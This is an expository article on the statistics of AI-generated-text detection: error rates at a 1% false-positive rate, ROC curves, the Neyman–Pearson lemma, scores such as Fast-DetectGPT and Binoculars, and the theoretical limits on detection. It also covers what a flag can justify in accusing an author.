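# AI-text detection at a 1% false-positive rate, and the evidence needed to accuse an author

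## What a detector's error rates measure

An AI-text detector is a program that gives a document a higher score the more its text looks like the output of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude. Schools, journals and publishers run detectors on work that people submit as their own. Detectors sometimes mistakenly flag text that a human wrote or pass text that a model wrote. The conclusions anyone can draw from a score depend heavily on how often each mistake happens.

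Suppose a student hands in a 700-word essay for a course that forbids AI assistance. The instructor pastes it into a detector, which returns a score of 93 out of 100. The instructor can do nothing, ask the student for drafts, or open a misconduct case.

The 93 could measure something other than the probability that AI wrote the essay. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) lists other possible meanings of a figure such as "98% AI-generated": the fraction of sentences that look AI-like, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw model output rescaled to resemble a probability. Tests of commercial products also give reason not to read scores as probabilities. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran several detectors on 1,992 human passages and on matching passages from four language models. For one product, OriginalityAI, the cut-off that best separated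 human from AI text was 0.72 on résumés and 0.003 on excerpts from novels, on a scale from 0 to 1. With those cut-offs, a score of 0.5 would classify a résumé as human and an excerpt from a novel as AI.

### Two hypotheses, two errors

A detector with a cut-off is a statistical test, and its error rates have exact definitions even where its scores have no clear meaning. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, write the usual version of the test as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that a human wrote the text. The alternative hypothesis, H₁, is that a language model wrote it. The detector computes a score s, compares it with a threshold τ, and flags the text if s is at least τ. A flag rejects the null hypothesis. (Which score makes the best test is a separate matter, and it turns on the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable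 the text is under H₁ than under H₀.)

Two rates describe how the test behaves:

- False-positive rate: FPR(τ) = Pr(s ≥ τ | a human wrote the text)
- True-positive rate, or power: TPR(τ) = Pr(s ≥ τ | a model wrote the text)

The share of AI text that the detector misses is 1 − TPR. Statisticians call a false positive a type I error and a miss a type II error. Medical writers call the TPR "sensitivity" and 1 − FPR "specificity".

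The distribution of scores over human-written documents is the null distribution, and the FPR is the fraction of it at or above the threshold. To get an FPR of 1%, one scores a set of human documents (the calibration set) and sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of them reach. AI text is used only afterwards, to measure the TPR. The two rates can therefore change independently. The release of a new language model can lower a detector's TPR, for example, and a new group of human writers can change its FPR.

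This way of thinking about tests comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they gave up on learning whether each separate hypothesis is true and looked instead for rules of behaviour that keep mistakes rare over many uses, such as a rule that rejects a true hypothesis "not more, say, than once in a hundred times". They added that we learn nothing from such a rule about whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. The instructor has only one particular case to judge, but a 1% FPR is a property of the procedure that produced the flag and is the same whichever student's essay is tested.

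### What happens when the threshold moves

The table below gives invented but plausible results for a detector that scored 1,000 human essays and 1,000 AI essays from 0 to 100.

| Threshold | Human essays flagged | AI essays flagged | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 250 | 990 | 25% | 99% |
| 50 | 100 | 960 | 10% | 96% |
| 70 | 50 | 910 | 5% | 91% |
| 90 | 10 | 700 | 1% | 70% |
| 98 | 1 | 350 | 0.1% | 35% |

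The student's 93 earns a flag in every row but the last. Nothing about the essay differs between the rows, only the threshold.

Raising the threshold protects human authors but lets more AI essays through, and the tradeoff gets steadily worse. Going from 50 to 90 spares 90 human authors and lets through 260 more AI essays, or about three for each person spared. Going from 90 to 98 spares nine more people and lets through another 350 AI essays, about 39 for each. No theorem determines where to stop. Neyman and Pearson compared the choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, where the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but that the investigator must decide how to balance them.

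Real detectors do not always trade one error for the other as smoothly as in the invented table. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, the FPR of the commercial detector GPTZero stayed at 0.71% for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, presumably because almost all its scores were near one end of the scale or the other. OriginalityAI behaved more like the table. As the threshold rose over the same range, its FPR fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, and the share of Claude Opus 4 text it missed grew from 30% to 42%.

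### Why one average hides the strict end

Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. Random guessing gives 0.5. Joining the points of the invented table with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.976, so the AI essay scores higher in roughly 976,000 of the million possible pairs of one AI essay and one human essay.

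A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no AI essays at a 1% FPR. The part of the ROC curve with an FPR of at most 1% takes up only a hundredth of the plot's width, so it can change the AUROC by at most 0.01. Suppose a second detector gives its eleven highest scores to human essays and from there on follows the same curve as the first. Its AUROC is about 0.971, hardly different from the first detector's. But any threshold low enough to catch an AI essay also flags at least eleven of the 1,000 human essays, so its TPR at 1% FPR is zero, compared with 70% for the first detector.

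Published measurements show the same kind of gap, if less extreme. A detector with an AUROC in the high 0.8s can miss most of the texts it is meant to catch at a 1% FPR. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li, 2024) reports a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught less than 20% of the AI text at that FPR. *ARB* (Perrone and Romano, 2026) compares two openly available detectors. On text that language models had written directly, Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983) but caught less at a 1% FPR (91.2% against 93.5%). When the AI class consisted of human texts that a model had rewritten, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.874 and caught only 30.8% at the same FPR.

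A detector can also have a high AUROC but a badly placed threshold. On text from Claude Opus 4, OriginalityAI's AUROC was at least 0.98 in each of the six genres that Jabarian and Imas tested, so it almost always scored AI passages above human ones. But at a threshold of 0.5, which looks like a natural choice, it missed 37% of that model's passages, because many AI passages scored low and the human ones usually scored even lower.

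*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) proposes a weighted AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates (FPRs), on the grounds that the ordinary version includes rates at which nobody would run a detector. The weight halves with every five percentage points of FPR, so half of it lies below an FPR of 5%, but only about 13% lies below 1%. The weighted score is therefore only a partial solution for anyone interested in performance at 1%.

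The simpler fix is to report one point on the curve. According to *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023), most earlier studies relied on AUROC, but two groups had begun to report the TPR at a 1% FPR as well, because two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.99 can differ greatly for the person using them. *DACTYL* (2025) reviewed 20 detection papers and found that their primary metrics still varied widely, which makes detectors hard to compare across papers and years. Tufts and colleagues argue that the TPR at a fixed FPR should be the standard.

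### What "TPR at 1% FPR" reports

The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of some collection of AI texts that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 1% of some collection of human texts. In the invented table, that share is 70%. Jabarian and Imas recommend that institutions also start from the FPR, using what they call a policy cap. The institution first decides what FPR it can tolerate, then finds the threshold at which each detector meets that limit, and only then compares how much AI text the detectors miss. Comparing detectors at a shared threshold such as 0.5 would be pointless because each has its own scale.

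A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) depends on which human texts it was measured on, and "a 1% FPR" does not specify them. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, set thresholds for a 1% FPR on peer reviews from one AI conference, ICLR, then applied them to reviews not used to set them, from ICLR and a second conference, NeurIPS. In their main results, the actual FPR ranged from 0.4% to 1.8%. This was a mild change of population, since all the reviews were of the same kind of paper, in the same field, and from before ChatGPT. A threshold set on news articles may or may not do much worse on undergraduate essays, and the 1% figure alone is not enough to tell. The rate is also an average over writers. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) defines a separate FPR for each student, and an average of 1% is compatible with one student in a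 hundred being flagged on every honest essay and the rest never being flagged.

The phrase "1% false-positive rate" also omits the base rate, which is the share of AI-written documents among those the institution tests. The 1% is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags. People often mistake it for the share of flagged essays that are human-written, and conclude that a flagged student is 99% likely to have used AI. The invented table has equal numbers of human and AI essays only to make it easy to read, and a real class may have any mixture.

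The acceptable false-positive rate also depends on what the flag is used for. Someone filtering AI text out of a training corpus can tolerate discarding some human documents, as *DACTYL* points out, whereas a plagiarism checker has reason to prefer a higher threshold. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia think a loosely calibrated screen may be enough if a flag only decides which papers a person reads first. If a flag can lead to the rejection of a paper or an integrity case, they want the institution to be able to state the screen's error rate and the assumptions under which it holds. One per cent is a convention that suits some of these uses, and a stricter rate can mean missing much more AI text. In the peer-review tests, Binoculars caught 45% of the reviews by GPT-4o (an OpenAI model) at a target false-positive rate of 1%, and 17% at a target of 0.1%.

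### Resemblance, origin and misconduct

An instructor who says "the detector found AI in this essay" could mean that the text resembles model output, that a model produced it, or that the student broke a rule. Schnell treats each step from one claim to the next as a separate inference that needs further evidence or assumptions.

The test measures how closely a text resembles AI writing. A score of 93 means that at most a few per cent of the texts in the calibration set look as much like AI writing as the essay does. An essay that a student wrote alone can score that high.

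The claim that a model produced a text is about how the text was written, and it can't be judged right or wrong until "produced" is defined. A student may write a draft and have a model polish it, or have a model write the draft and then rework every sentence. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) distinguishes evaluators who want to find any AI involvement from those who want to find text that is mostly AI-written. The two groups label the same document differently, so a detector's error rates differ between them even though its scores are the same.

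Whether someone has committed misconduct depends on the rules as well as on how the text was produced. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia compare two peer reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot, which breaks the rules, and then writes the whole review unaided. An AI-text detector will tend to flag the first reviewer more readily than the second. Rules also differ between institutions. In 2026, NeurIPS did not require authors to mention routine language editing by AI, while ICLR did, so an undeclared grammar check could break ICLR's rules but not those of NeurIPS.

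They propose changing the hypotheses so that the null becomes "a permitted way of working produced this text". The error rate under that null can be quite different from the advertised one, because a threshold calibrated on unaided human writing may not hold the same error rate for people who use permitted help. Yu and colleagues had a model edit human-written reviews to different degrees and then ran Binoculars at its 1% threshold. It flagged 2.7% of the reviews after the lightest editing, 5.3% after moderate editing and 9.4% after extensive editing. At a conference that permits such editing, all of the flagged reviewers would have followed the rules.

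## The most powerful test and how detectors approximate it

A detector needs a score as well as a threshold. At a given false-positive rate (FPR), a better score catches more AI text. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper, gives the best possible score when the distributions of human and AI text are known exactly. In practice nobody knows them exactly, but most published scores can be understood as approximations to the ideal one.

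### The lemma

Let p₀(x) be the probability that a human writes exactly the text x, and p₁(x) the probability that the language model does. Both are minuscule for anything as long as an essay, but their ratio need not be. The likelihood ratio is

L(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

Fix the highest acceptable FPR, α. Now take the test that flags x whenever L(x) exceeds a cutoff c, with c chosen to make the FPR exactly α. According to the lemma, no other test with an FPR of at most α has a higher true-positive rate (TPR). (If no cutoff gives exactly α, the test flags texts right at the cutoff with a suitable probability.)

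An invented example with five kinds of essay shows why. Imagine 1,000 human essays and 1,000 AI essays:

| Kind of essay | Human essays | AI essays | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 4 | 300 | 75 |
| C | 5 | 150 | 30 |
| D | 90 | 250 | 2.8 |
| E | 900 | 100 | 0.11 |

At a 1% FPR, the tester can flag ten human essays. Flagging kinds A, B and C reaches that limit exactly and catches 650 AI essays, a TPR of 65%. If the tester instead started with the kinds most common among AI essays, they would flag B and then D, which adds fewer than three AI essays for each human essay flagged. They would reach the limit at a TPR of about 32%. The likelihood ratio is the number of AI essays caught per human essay flagged, so working down from the highest ratio catches the most AI essays for a given limit on flagged human essays. Cosma Shalizi's *The Shadow Price of Power* (2009)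 develops an economic interpretation of the lemma.

The proof is short. Let R(x) be 1 if the ratio test flags x and 0 if it doesn't, and let S(x) be the same for some rival test with an FPR of at most α. Then for every text x,

[R(x) − S(x)] · [p₁(x) − c·p₀(x)] ≥ 0

If the ratio test flags x, the second bracket is positive and the first is 0 or 1. If it doesn't, the second bracket is zero or negative and the first is 0 or −1. Either way the product can't be negative. Adding up over all texts turns the p₁ terms into TPRs and the p₀ terms into FPRs:

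TPR(R) − TPR(S) ≥ c · [FPR(R) − FPR(S)]

The ratio test's FPR is α and the rival's is at most α, so the right-hand side is at least zero. The rival's TPR therefore cannot exceed the ratio test's.

Only the ranking of texts matters here, so any score that rises with L(x) gives the same test. The logarithm is a convenient choice because it breaks into a sum. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and

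log L(x) = Σₜ [ log p₁(xₜ | earlier tokens) − log p₀(xₜ | earlier tokens) ]

Each token adds a little evidence for one hypothesis or the other.

The lemma assumes that the tester knows p₀ and p₁ and that each hypothesis has only one distribution, although human writers differ from one another. It also assumes that the tester chose α beforehand. An instructor who sees a 93 and then picks the strictest threshold that still flags it has no fixed FPR, because a different score would have led to a different threshold. Even the most powerful test may still be poor. If p₀ and p₁ were identical, the ratio would be 1 for every text, and no test with a 1% FPR could catch more than 1% of AI text. Shalizi's *Learning Your Way to Maximum Power* (2010) addresses the more realistic problem of learning a powerful test from data.

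### An example with bell curves

Suppose a detector's scores for human texts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for AI texts follow the same curve shifted up by d. The likelihood ratio at a score s is exp(ds − d²/2). This ratio rises with s, so the best test based on the score flags every text that scores above a threshold.

For a 1% FPR the threshold is 2.33, because 1% of the human curve lies above that point. The TPR is the share of the AI curve above the threshold, which is 1 − Φ(2.33 − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is Φ(d/√2).

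| d | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Likelihood ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 6 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 14 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% | 12 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 4 |

At d = 2 the AUROC is 0.92, yet the detector misses 63% of AI texts at a 1% FPR. The last column shows how many times more probable a score just over the threshold is for AI text than for human text. This ratio is only 14 when d = 2, so a flag at a 1% FPR should not be read as making AI authorship 100 times more probable than before. The ratio is only 4 when d = 4, because a typical AI text then scores 4, and the threshold score of 2.33 is unusual for either kind of author.

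Real scores only sometimes fit this bell-curve model. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) tested two well-known detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on text from ChatGPT, and both had an AUROC of 0.947. Bell curves with that AUROC would be about 2.3 standard deviations apart and give a TPR of 48% at a 1% FPR. Fast-DetectGPT's TPR was 52%, but Binoculars' was 91%, because the tails of their score distributions differ.

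The equal widths of the two curves also matter. If AI scores cluster more tightly, say with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the likelihood ratio peaks at a score of about 2.7 and then falls, so the best test flags a band of scores instead of everything above a line. A score above about 4.2 is more probable for a human text than for an AI text.

### The half of the ratio that a tester can get

A language model generates text by calculating a probability for every possible next token, drawing one, and repeating. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text x gives p₁(x). Anyone can calculate p₁(x) for a model whose developer has published its weights.

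Closed models are harder to test for because their providers may not reveal token probabilities. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, note that several commercial services do report them. For services that don't, they estimate the probabilities by asking the model to continue the same passage many times. With 1,000 samples at each position, their test did nearly as well in most settings as with exact probabilities. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the part of a proprietary model's distribution that its provider doesn't reveal. A tester with no probabilities can still generate a thousand AI essays on the same assignment, using many models and prompts because the tester may not know which ones a student would have used.

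Nothing comparable exists for p₀. Nobody can look up the probability that a student would choose a given next word, or have the student write the same essay a thousand times from scratch. A tester can only collect texts that particular people have already written for particular tasks. *AdaDetectGPT* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls it reasonable to assume a supply of human text, since large collections such as Wikipedia are easy to get. Wikipedia does provide enough text, but it is not a sample of first-year essays.

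A language model may be a poor stand-in for human writers, even though it learns from human text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains that models reflect how people write collectively, while each person chooses words according to their own meaning and intentions. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) treats human writing as a class of distributions, one for each writer or style. It constructs a test with provable guarantees for that setting, but the test requires knowledge of the class, which the paper describes as generally unavailable in practice.

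### Scores built from token probabilities

The oldest scores use only the numerator of the ratio. A detector runs the text through a language model and records how probable each token was, given the tokens before it. The likelihood score is the average log-probability. Reversing its sign gives the log-perplexity, informally called "surprise". A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.7 to this measure, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. The rank score instead uses each token's position in the model's ranked list of candidates, so the top choice counts as 1 and the fiftieth as 50. Low surprise and low rank numbers count as signs of AI.

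Zhou and colleagues use an imaginary language with only two words, yes and no, to show how the numerator alone can fail. Suppose a model uses the two words equally often, while humans choose yes 90% of the time. Every 20-word text then has the same probability under the model, about one in a million, and so the same likelihood score. The likelihood ratio still works well, because a text with 18 yeses is about 1,600 times more probable from a human than from the model, and a text with ten is about 27,000 times more probable from the model.

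In real text, a more familiar problem is an unusual topic. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, a detector assigns a low probability to "capybara" and "astrophysicist" appearing in the same sentence. The text's surprise was therefore 2.20, well above the average for both human and AI text, so a detector using surprise alone would classify it as human. The true likelihood ratio would mostly avoid this problem, because an odd topic makes a text improbable whether a human or an AI wrote it, and the effect largely cancels.

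Fast-DetectGPT deals with the problem by comparing the text with what the model would have written in its place. Its score is

(log p(x) − μ) / σ

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the actual text. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of the tokens the model might have chosen instead at each position, given the same preceding words. A strange topic lowers log p(x), but it usually lowers μ too. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, AI text typically scored about 3 and human text about 0. They caught 80% of ChatGPT's text at a 1% FPR, compared with 52% in Liang and Li's later test.

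Binoculars takes a ratio instead of a difference, and uses two closely related models, M₁ and M₂:

B(x) = log-perplexity of x under M₁ / cross-perplexity of M₁ and M₂ on x

The numerator is the surprise of the actual tokens. The denominator is the average surprise of one model's predictions under the other model, which serves as a baseline for that passage. Low values point to AI, and Hans and colleagues flag texts that score below 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars flagged it despite its high raw surprise.

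Li and colleagues' experiments suggest how much a baseline helps. They had three models continue the openings of human texts from three collections, then scored the results with the same models that had written them. At a 5% FPR, the likelihood score caught 63% of the unedited AI text on average, and the rank score caught 71%. Subtracting the model's expected surprise from the actual surprise caught 92%, as did Binoculars, which used its own pair of models. So even a tester who has the right numerator catches much less AI text by ranking texts on it alone than by also using a baseline.

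But the baseline in these scores is still not p₀. In Fast-DetectGPT, μ comes from a language model and would be the same whoever the human writers were. The score measures whether a text is typical of a model, not whether a model is a more probable source than a human. Hans and colleagues acknowledge this by calling Binoculars a "machine-text detector", meaning that it estimates how likely a similar model is to have produced the text. They list memorised passages and non-native writers among the cases where the distinction matters. A person whose word choices are typical of a model will get an AI-like score, and no threshold can separate that person's text from a model's text with the same score.

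The score in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the form of the lemma. It is the log of the ratio between the text's probability under an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to behave as an assistant) and its probability under the base model it came from. The paper derives the score from the theory of how developers train assistants on human preferences, but it has the form of a log-likelihood ratio, with the base model standing in for human writers. How well the base model does this seems to vary. On the DetectRL benchmark, the method averaged 91.8 across several accuracy measures with a pair of small Llama models, compared with 87.7 for Binoculars using the same pair. With a pair of Gemma models, it averaged 77.1, slightly below Binoculars.

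### Trained classifiers

Another approach is to skip the probabilities and train a classifier on labelled examples of human and AI text. If the training set has equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier's output for a text x is the share of AI texts among all texts like it:

s(x) = p₁(x) / [p₁(x) + p₀(x)], which rearranges to s/(1 − s) = p₁(x)/p₀(x)

If the training set has equal numbers of human and AI texts, an output of 0.93 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13. With three AI texts for every human one, the same output would correspond to a ratio of only 4.4. The conversion also requires good calibration, meaning that in a balanced collection about 93% of the texts that receive a 0.93 are AI-written.

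A classifier can make a good test without being calibrated, since the lemma requires only the right ranking. But turning a score into a likelihood ratio does require calibration, and the genre-dependent cut-offs in Jabarian and Imas's tests are a reason not to assume that commercial products are calibrated. The student's score of 93 therefore can't simply be converted into a likelihood ratio of 13.

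A classifier learns the ratio between its two training collections, one of human text and one of AI text. Liang and Li trained a standard classifier, RoBERTa-Large, on text from one 2023 model, Claude-Instant. At a 1% FPR, it caught 99.8% of other text from that model but only 14% of text from ChatGPT. A developer can easily fix this by generating text from ChatGPT and adding it to the training set. But if the human text in the training set is unlike the writing of the people being tested, the developer has to find more people like them and make sure they wrote unaided.

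### What the mathematical guarantees cover

*AdaDetectGPT*, Radvand and colleagues' tests and *Steer-to-Detect* all come with theorems about their error rates. These theorems control different errors and rest on different assumptions, so they do not all guarantee that few innocent people will be flagged.

AdaDetectGPT modifies Fast-DetectGPT's score by passing each token's log-probability through a function that it learns from human passages to separate human and AI scores. If the same model generated and scores the text, the total approaches a standard normal distribution as the text gets longer. Zhou and colleagues can then take a threshold from the normal curve without a calibration set. However, the error rate α that this threshold fixes is the share of AI text that the detector misses, not the share of human text that it flags. With α at 1%, the threshold is −2.33 and the detector misses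 about 1% of the model's texts.

The FPR is then not set in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the number of human training passages grows, the FPR approaches that of the best function in the family they search, but that function may still flag many human-written passages. Their theorems also assume long texts, stable variances and access to the model's exact probabilities.

The scores depend heavily on whether the scoring model exactly matches the writing model. For an exact match, the theory gives AI text an average score of 0, but Bao and colleagues found AI text near 3 on the original score. The difference presumably arises because models favour their likelier tokens more strongly than the scoring probabilities imply. Human text in those experiments centred on 0, so a threshold of −2.33 would have flagged most of it. A tester who needs a 1% FPR from AdaDetectGPT would therefore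 have to set the threshold using human texts. Its advantage in ranking is also modest when the model is closed. On text from GPT-4o, the average AUROC rose from 0.957 to 0.959.

Radvand and colleagues do include the accused author's claim in the null hypothesis. They test for one particular model, A, and their null hypothesis is that a human or another model produced the text. The test compares the text's average surprise under A with the average expected from A's own choices, and attributes the text to A if the two differ by at most a tolerance t. As with the unequal bell curves, the test attributes a band of values to A, because a text can be too predictable for A as well as too surprising. Radvand and colleagues prove that both error rates fall exponentially with the length of the text.

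The proof's false-positive guarantee assumes that the true author's text has an average surprisal under A that differs from A's own average by more than a fixed amount. Radvand and colleagues argue that some assumption like this is unavoidable, because no test can separate identical distributions, and their experiments on human text are consistent with it. But the guarantee doesn't cover a student whose prose is as predictable to the model as the model's own, and an instructor can't rule that out from a single essay. The calculation also depends on the prompt, which an instructor rarely has. The null hypothesis includes text from other models, so the test isn't designed to catch a student who used one.

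The bounds can be very loose at ordinary lengths. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens (a little longer than the student's essay) and a tolerance of 1, the main bound on the probability of a miss is about 1.8, which gives no information because no probability exceeds 1. That tolerance is already generous, since the capybara passage's entire surprise was 2.20 per token. Lowering the bound to 5% would take a text of nearly 29,000 tokens. The test itself may do much better than its bound, and Radvand and colleagues report strong results on texts of practical length, but those results are measurements and don't guarantee similar performance on other writers.

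Steer-to-Detect applies the lemma most directly. It runs a text through a language model and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations partway through. Liang and Li learn this vector from labelled examples to move human and AI texts further apart. The method then averages the resulting activations into a single point on a sphere. Liang and Li assume that the points in each class follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. Under this assumption, the log-likelihood ratio is a projection onto the line between the two classes' centres, so by the lemma a threshold on the projection is the most powerful test based on the points. Their results on power depend on the assumption being right.

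The false-positive guarantee doesn't. Liang and Li calibrate the threshold on n fresh human texts and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is within

√(log(2/δ) / 2n) + 1/n

of α. This margin is wide for small samples: with 1,000 calibration texts and 95% confidence, a target of 1% guarantees only that the FPR is below about 5.4%. The argument uses nothing special about steering, so a tester could apply it to Binoculars or to a commercial classifier with continuous scores.

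The calibration texts must come from the same distribution as the human texts that the detector will be used on. Liang and Li show that both error rates can get worse when the distributions differ. For the instructor, that means calibrating on essays that comparable students wrote unaided for comparable assignments, which the detector's vendor may never have collected.

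## How overlap, length and editing limit any detector

The overlap between human and AI writing limits a detector's true-positive rate (TPR), however well a tester calibrates the threshold. Longer texts usually raise this limit, and editing can lower it.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no overlap. With p₀ for human text and p₁ for AI text, as before,

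TV = ½ Σₓ |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. There is an equivalent definition that is easier to use. Take any set of texts and subtract the probability that a human's text falls in it from the probability that a model's text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can give. The set that gives it contains every text that is more probable from the model than from a human.

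In the earlier example with five kinds of essay, kinds A to D are more common among AI essays than among human ones. Together they make up 900 of the 1,000 AI essays and 100 of the 1,000 human essays, so TV is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

A detector with a fixed threshold also picks out a set of texts, namely the ones it flags. The difference between its TPR and its false-positive rate (FPR) therefore can't exceed TV:

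TPR ≤ FPR + TV

At a 1% FPR, no detector catches more than 1% + TV of AI texts. In the example that ceiling is 81%, but the most powerful test catches only 65%, because the set that gives the full difference of 0.80 has an FPR of 10%. The gap is wider for two bell curves that are two standard deviations apart. Their TV is 0.68, so the ceiling is 69%, but the best test catches 37%.

Schnell shows that if human and AI texts are equally common, no detector can have an average error rate below (1 − TV)/2, which is 10% for the five kinds of essay. The error rate could be zero only if no text a human might write could also come from a model.

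### The argument that detection will get harder

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this ceiling into a limit on the whole ROC curve. The curve can't go above the line TPR = FPR + TV, which cuts off a triangle in the top left corner of the plot. Two sides of the triangle have length 1 − TV, so the area under the curve (the AUROC) is at most

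1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.68. Plagiarism detection would need to catch more than 90% of AI text with a false-positive rate below 1%. That requires a TV above 0.89, so the two distributions must overlap by less than 11%. If they are bell curves of equal width, TV must be above about 0.93.

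The inequality is beyond dispute, but Sadasivan and colleagues' conclusion also assumes that more advanced models imitate human text more closely. If they do, TV shrinks and the best possible detector gets worse. They offer two experiments in support. In one, they trained small networks of different sizes on an artificial language with three-token texts, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with a collection of human web text. They couldn't estimate TV directly because there are far too many possible texts, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The larger models again came closer to the human text.

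The second experiment is weak evidence about real text. Reducing a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens to five labels discards most of what could distinguish two texts. This can only lower TV, so the true value may be much higher than the estimates, and it doesn't necessarily fall when the estimates fall.

Current assistants also differ from GPT-2 because their developers train them to be helpful as well as to predict text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to the paper in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, noting that a model built to help people with moderate English skills could well write differently from them, and better. But anyone who trains a model to mimic a particular group of writers can reduce the total variation distance (TV) for that group, whatever the general trend.

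Another objection, from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is that TV is almost 1. A computer chooses tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, which calculates its output from a starting number called a seed. For a given prompt, a model can therefore produce at most one essay per seed, and a human would almost never write one of them word for word. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that no feasible computation could exploit this. They redefine TV to count only tests that run in a reasonable time, and their bound then holds with a negligible correction.

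### How small differences add up

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the inequality but argue that a detector often has more than one sample to work with. Suppose TV is δ for a single sentence. Then there is a set of sentences for which the model's probability of producing a member is exactly δ higher than a human's. A tester can count how many of a text's n sentences fall in that set and put the threshold halfway between the counts expected for human and model text. If the sentences are independent, each error rate is at most exp(−nδ²/2).

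With δ = 0.1, a single sentence is nearly useless, since the AUROC can't exceed 0.6. With 921 independent sentences, both error rates are at most 1%, but the student's 700-word essay has perhaps 35 sentences.

Their theorem gives the number of samples as proportional to 1/δ². They call this the number required, but their proof shows only that it is enough, by constructing a test that works with that many. Some differences can be detected with much less text. If one AI sentence in ten were something no human would write, and the other nine were indistinguishable from human sentences, δ would again be 0.1, but 44 sentences would be enough to catch 99% of AI texts without flagging any human ones.

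Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student for several essays per assignment. Chakraborty and colleagues do have a second theorem for dependent sentences, with a parameter ρ that runs from 0 (independence) to 1 (each sentence is expected to match the average of those before it). The theorem requires more text as ρ rises, and for an essay on a single topic its proof works only if ρ is below about δ/2, which is 0.05 when δ = 0.1. Above this level, the proof gives no guarantee for text of any length, although a detector might still succeed.

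In their experiments with models from 2023 and earlier, the AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as passages got longer. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when they gave it two independent passages from the same source instead of one. If its scores followed bell curves, the expected rise would be only to 0.81, so the pairing may have helped the classifier in other ways too.

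*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) also finds that AI texts become more compressible as they get longer, unlike human texts, so the difference between them grows with length. But a detector benefits only if it can handle texts of different lengths. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), variation in text length lowered a combined accuracy score by about 4.5% for neural classifiers and by 35–40% for statistical detectors.

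### The miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate

A result called the Chernoff–Stein lemma describes how quickly longer texts help when the FPR stays at 1%, or at any other fixed level. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, applied it to language models. For the most powerful test on n tokens, the miss rate falls roughly as

exp(−nD)

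where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token. To calculate D, one would take the tokens in human text and average log(p₀/p₁), the logarithm of how much more probable each token is from a human than from the model.

If D is 0.01, a text of 300 tokens gives exp(−3), or about 5%. That is not a forecast that the detector will miss 5% of such texts. The lemma is asymptotic, meaning that it gives the rate of decline for very long texts and ignores terms that still matter at the length of an essay. Bell curves show how much they matter. When each token contributes only a little evidence, the total log-likelihood ratio roughly follows a bell curve for each kind of author, and the two curves are √(2nD) standard deviations apart. With D = 0.01:

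| Tokens | exp(−nD) | Miss rate at 1% FPR with bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 300 | 5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 1.6% |
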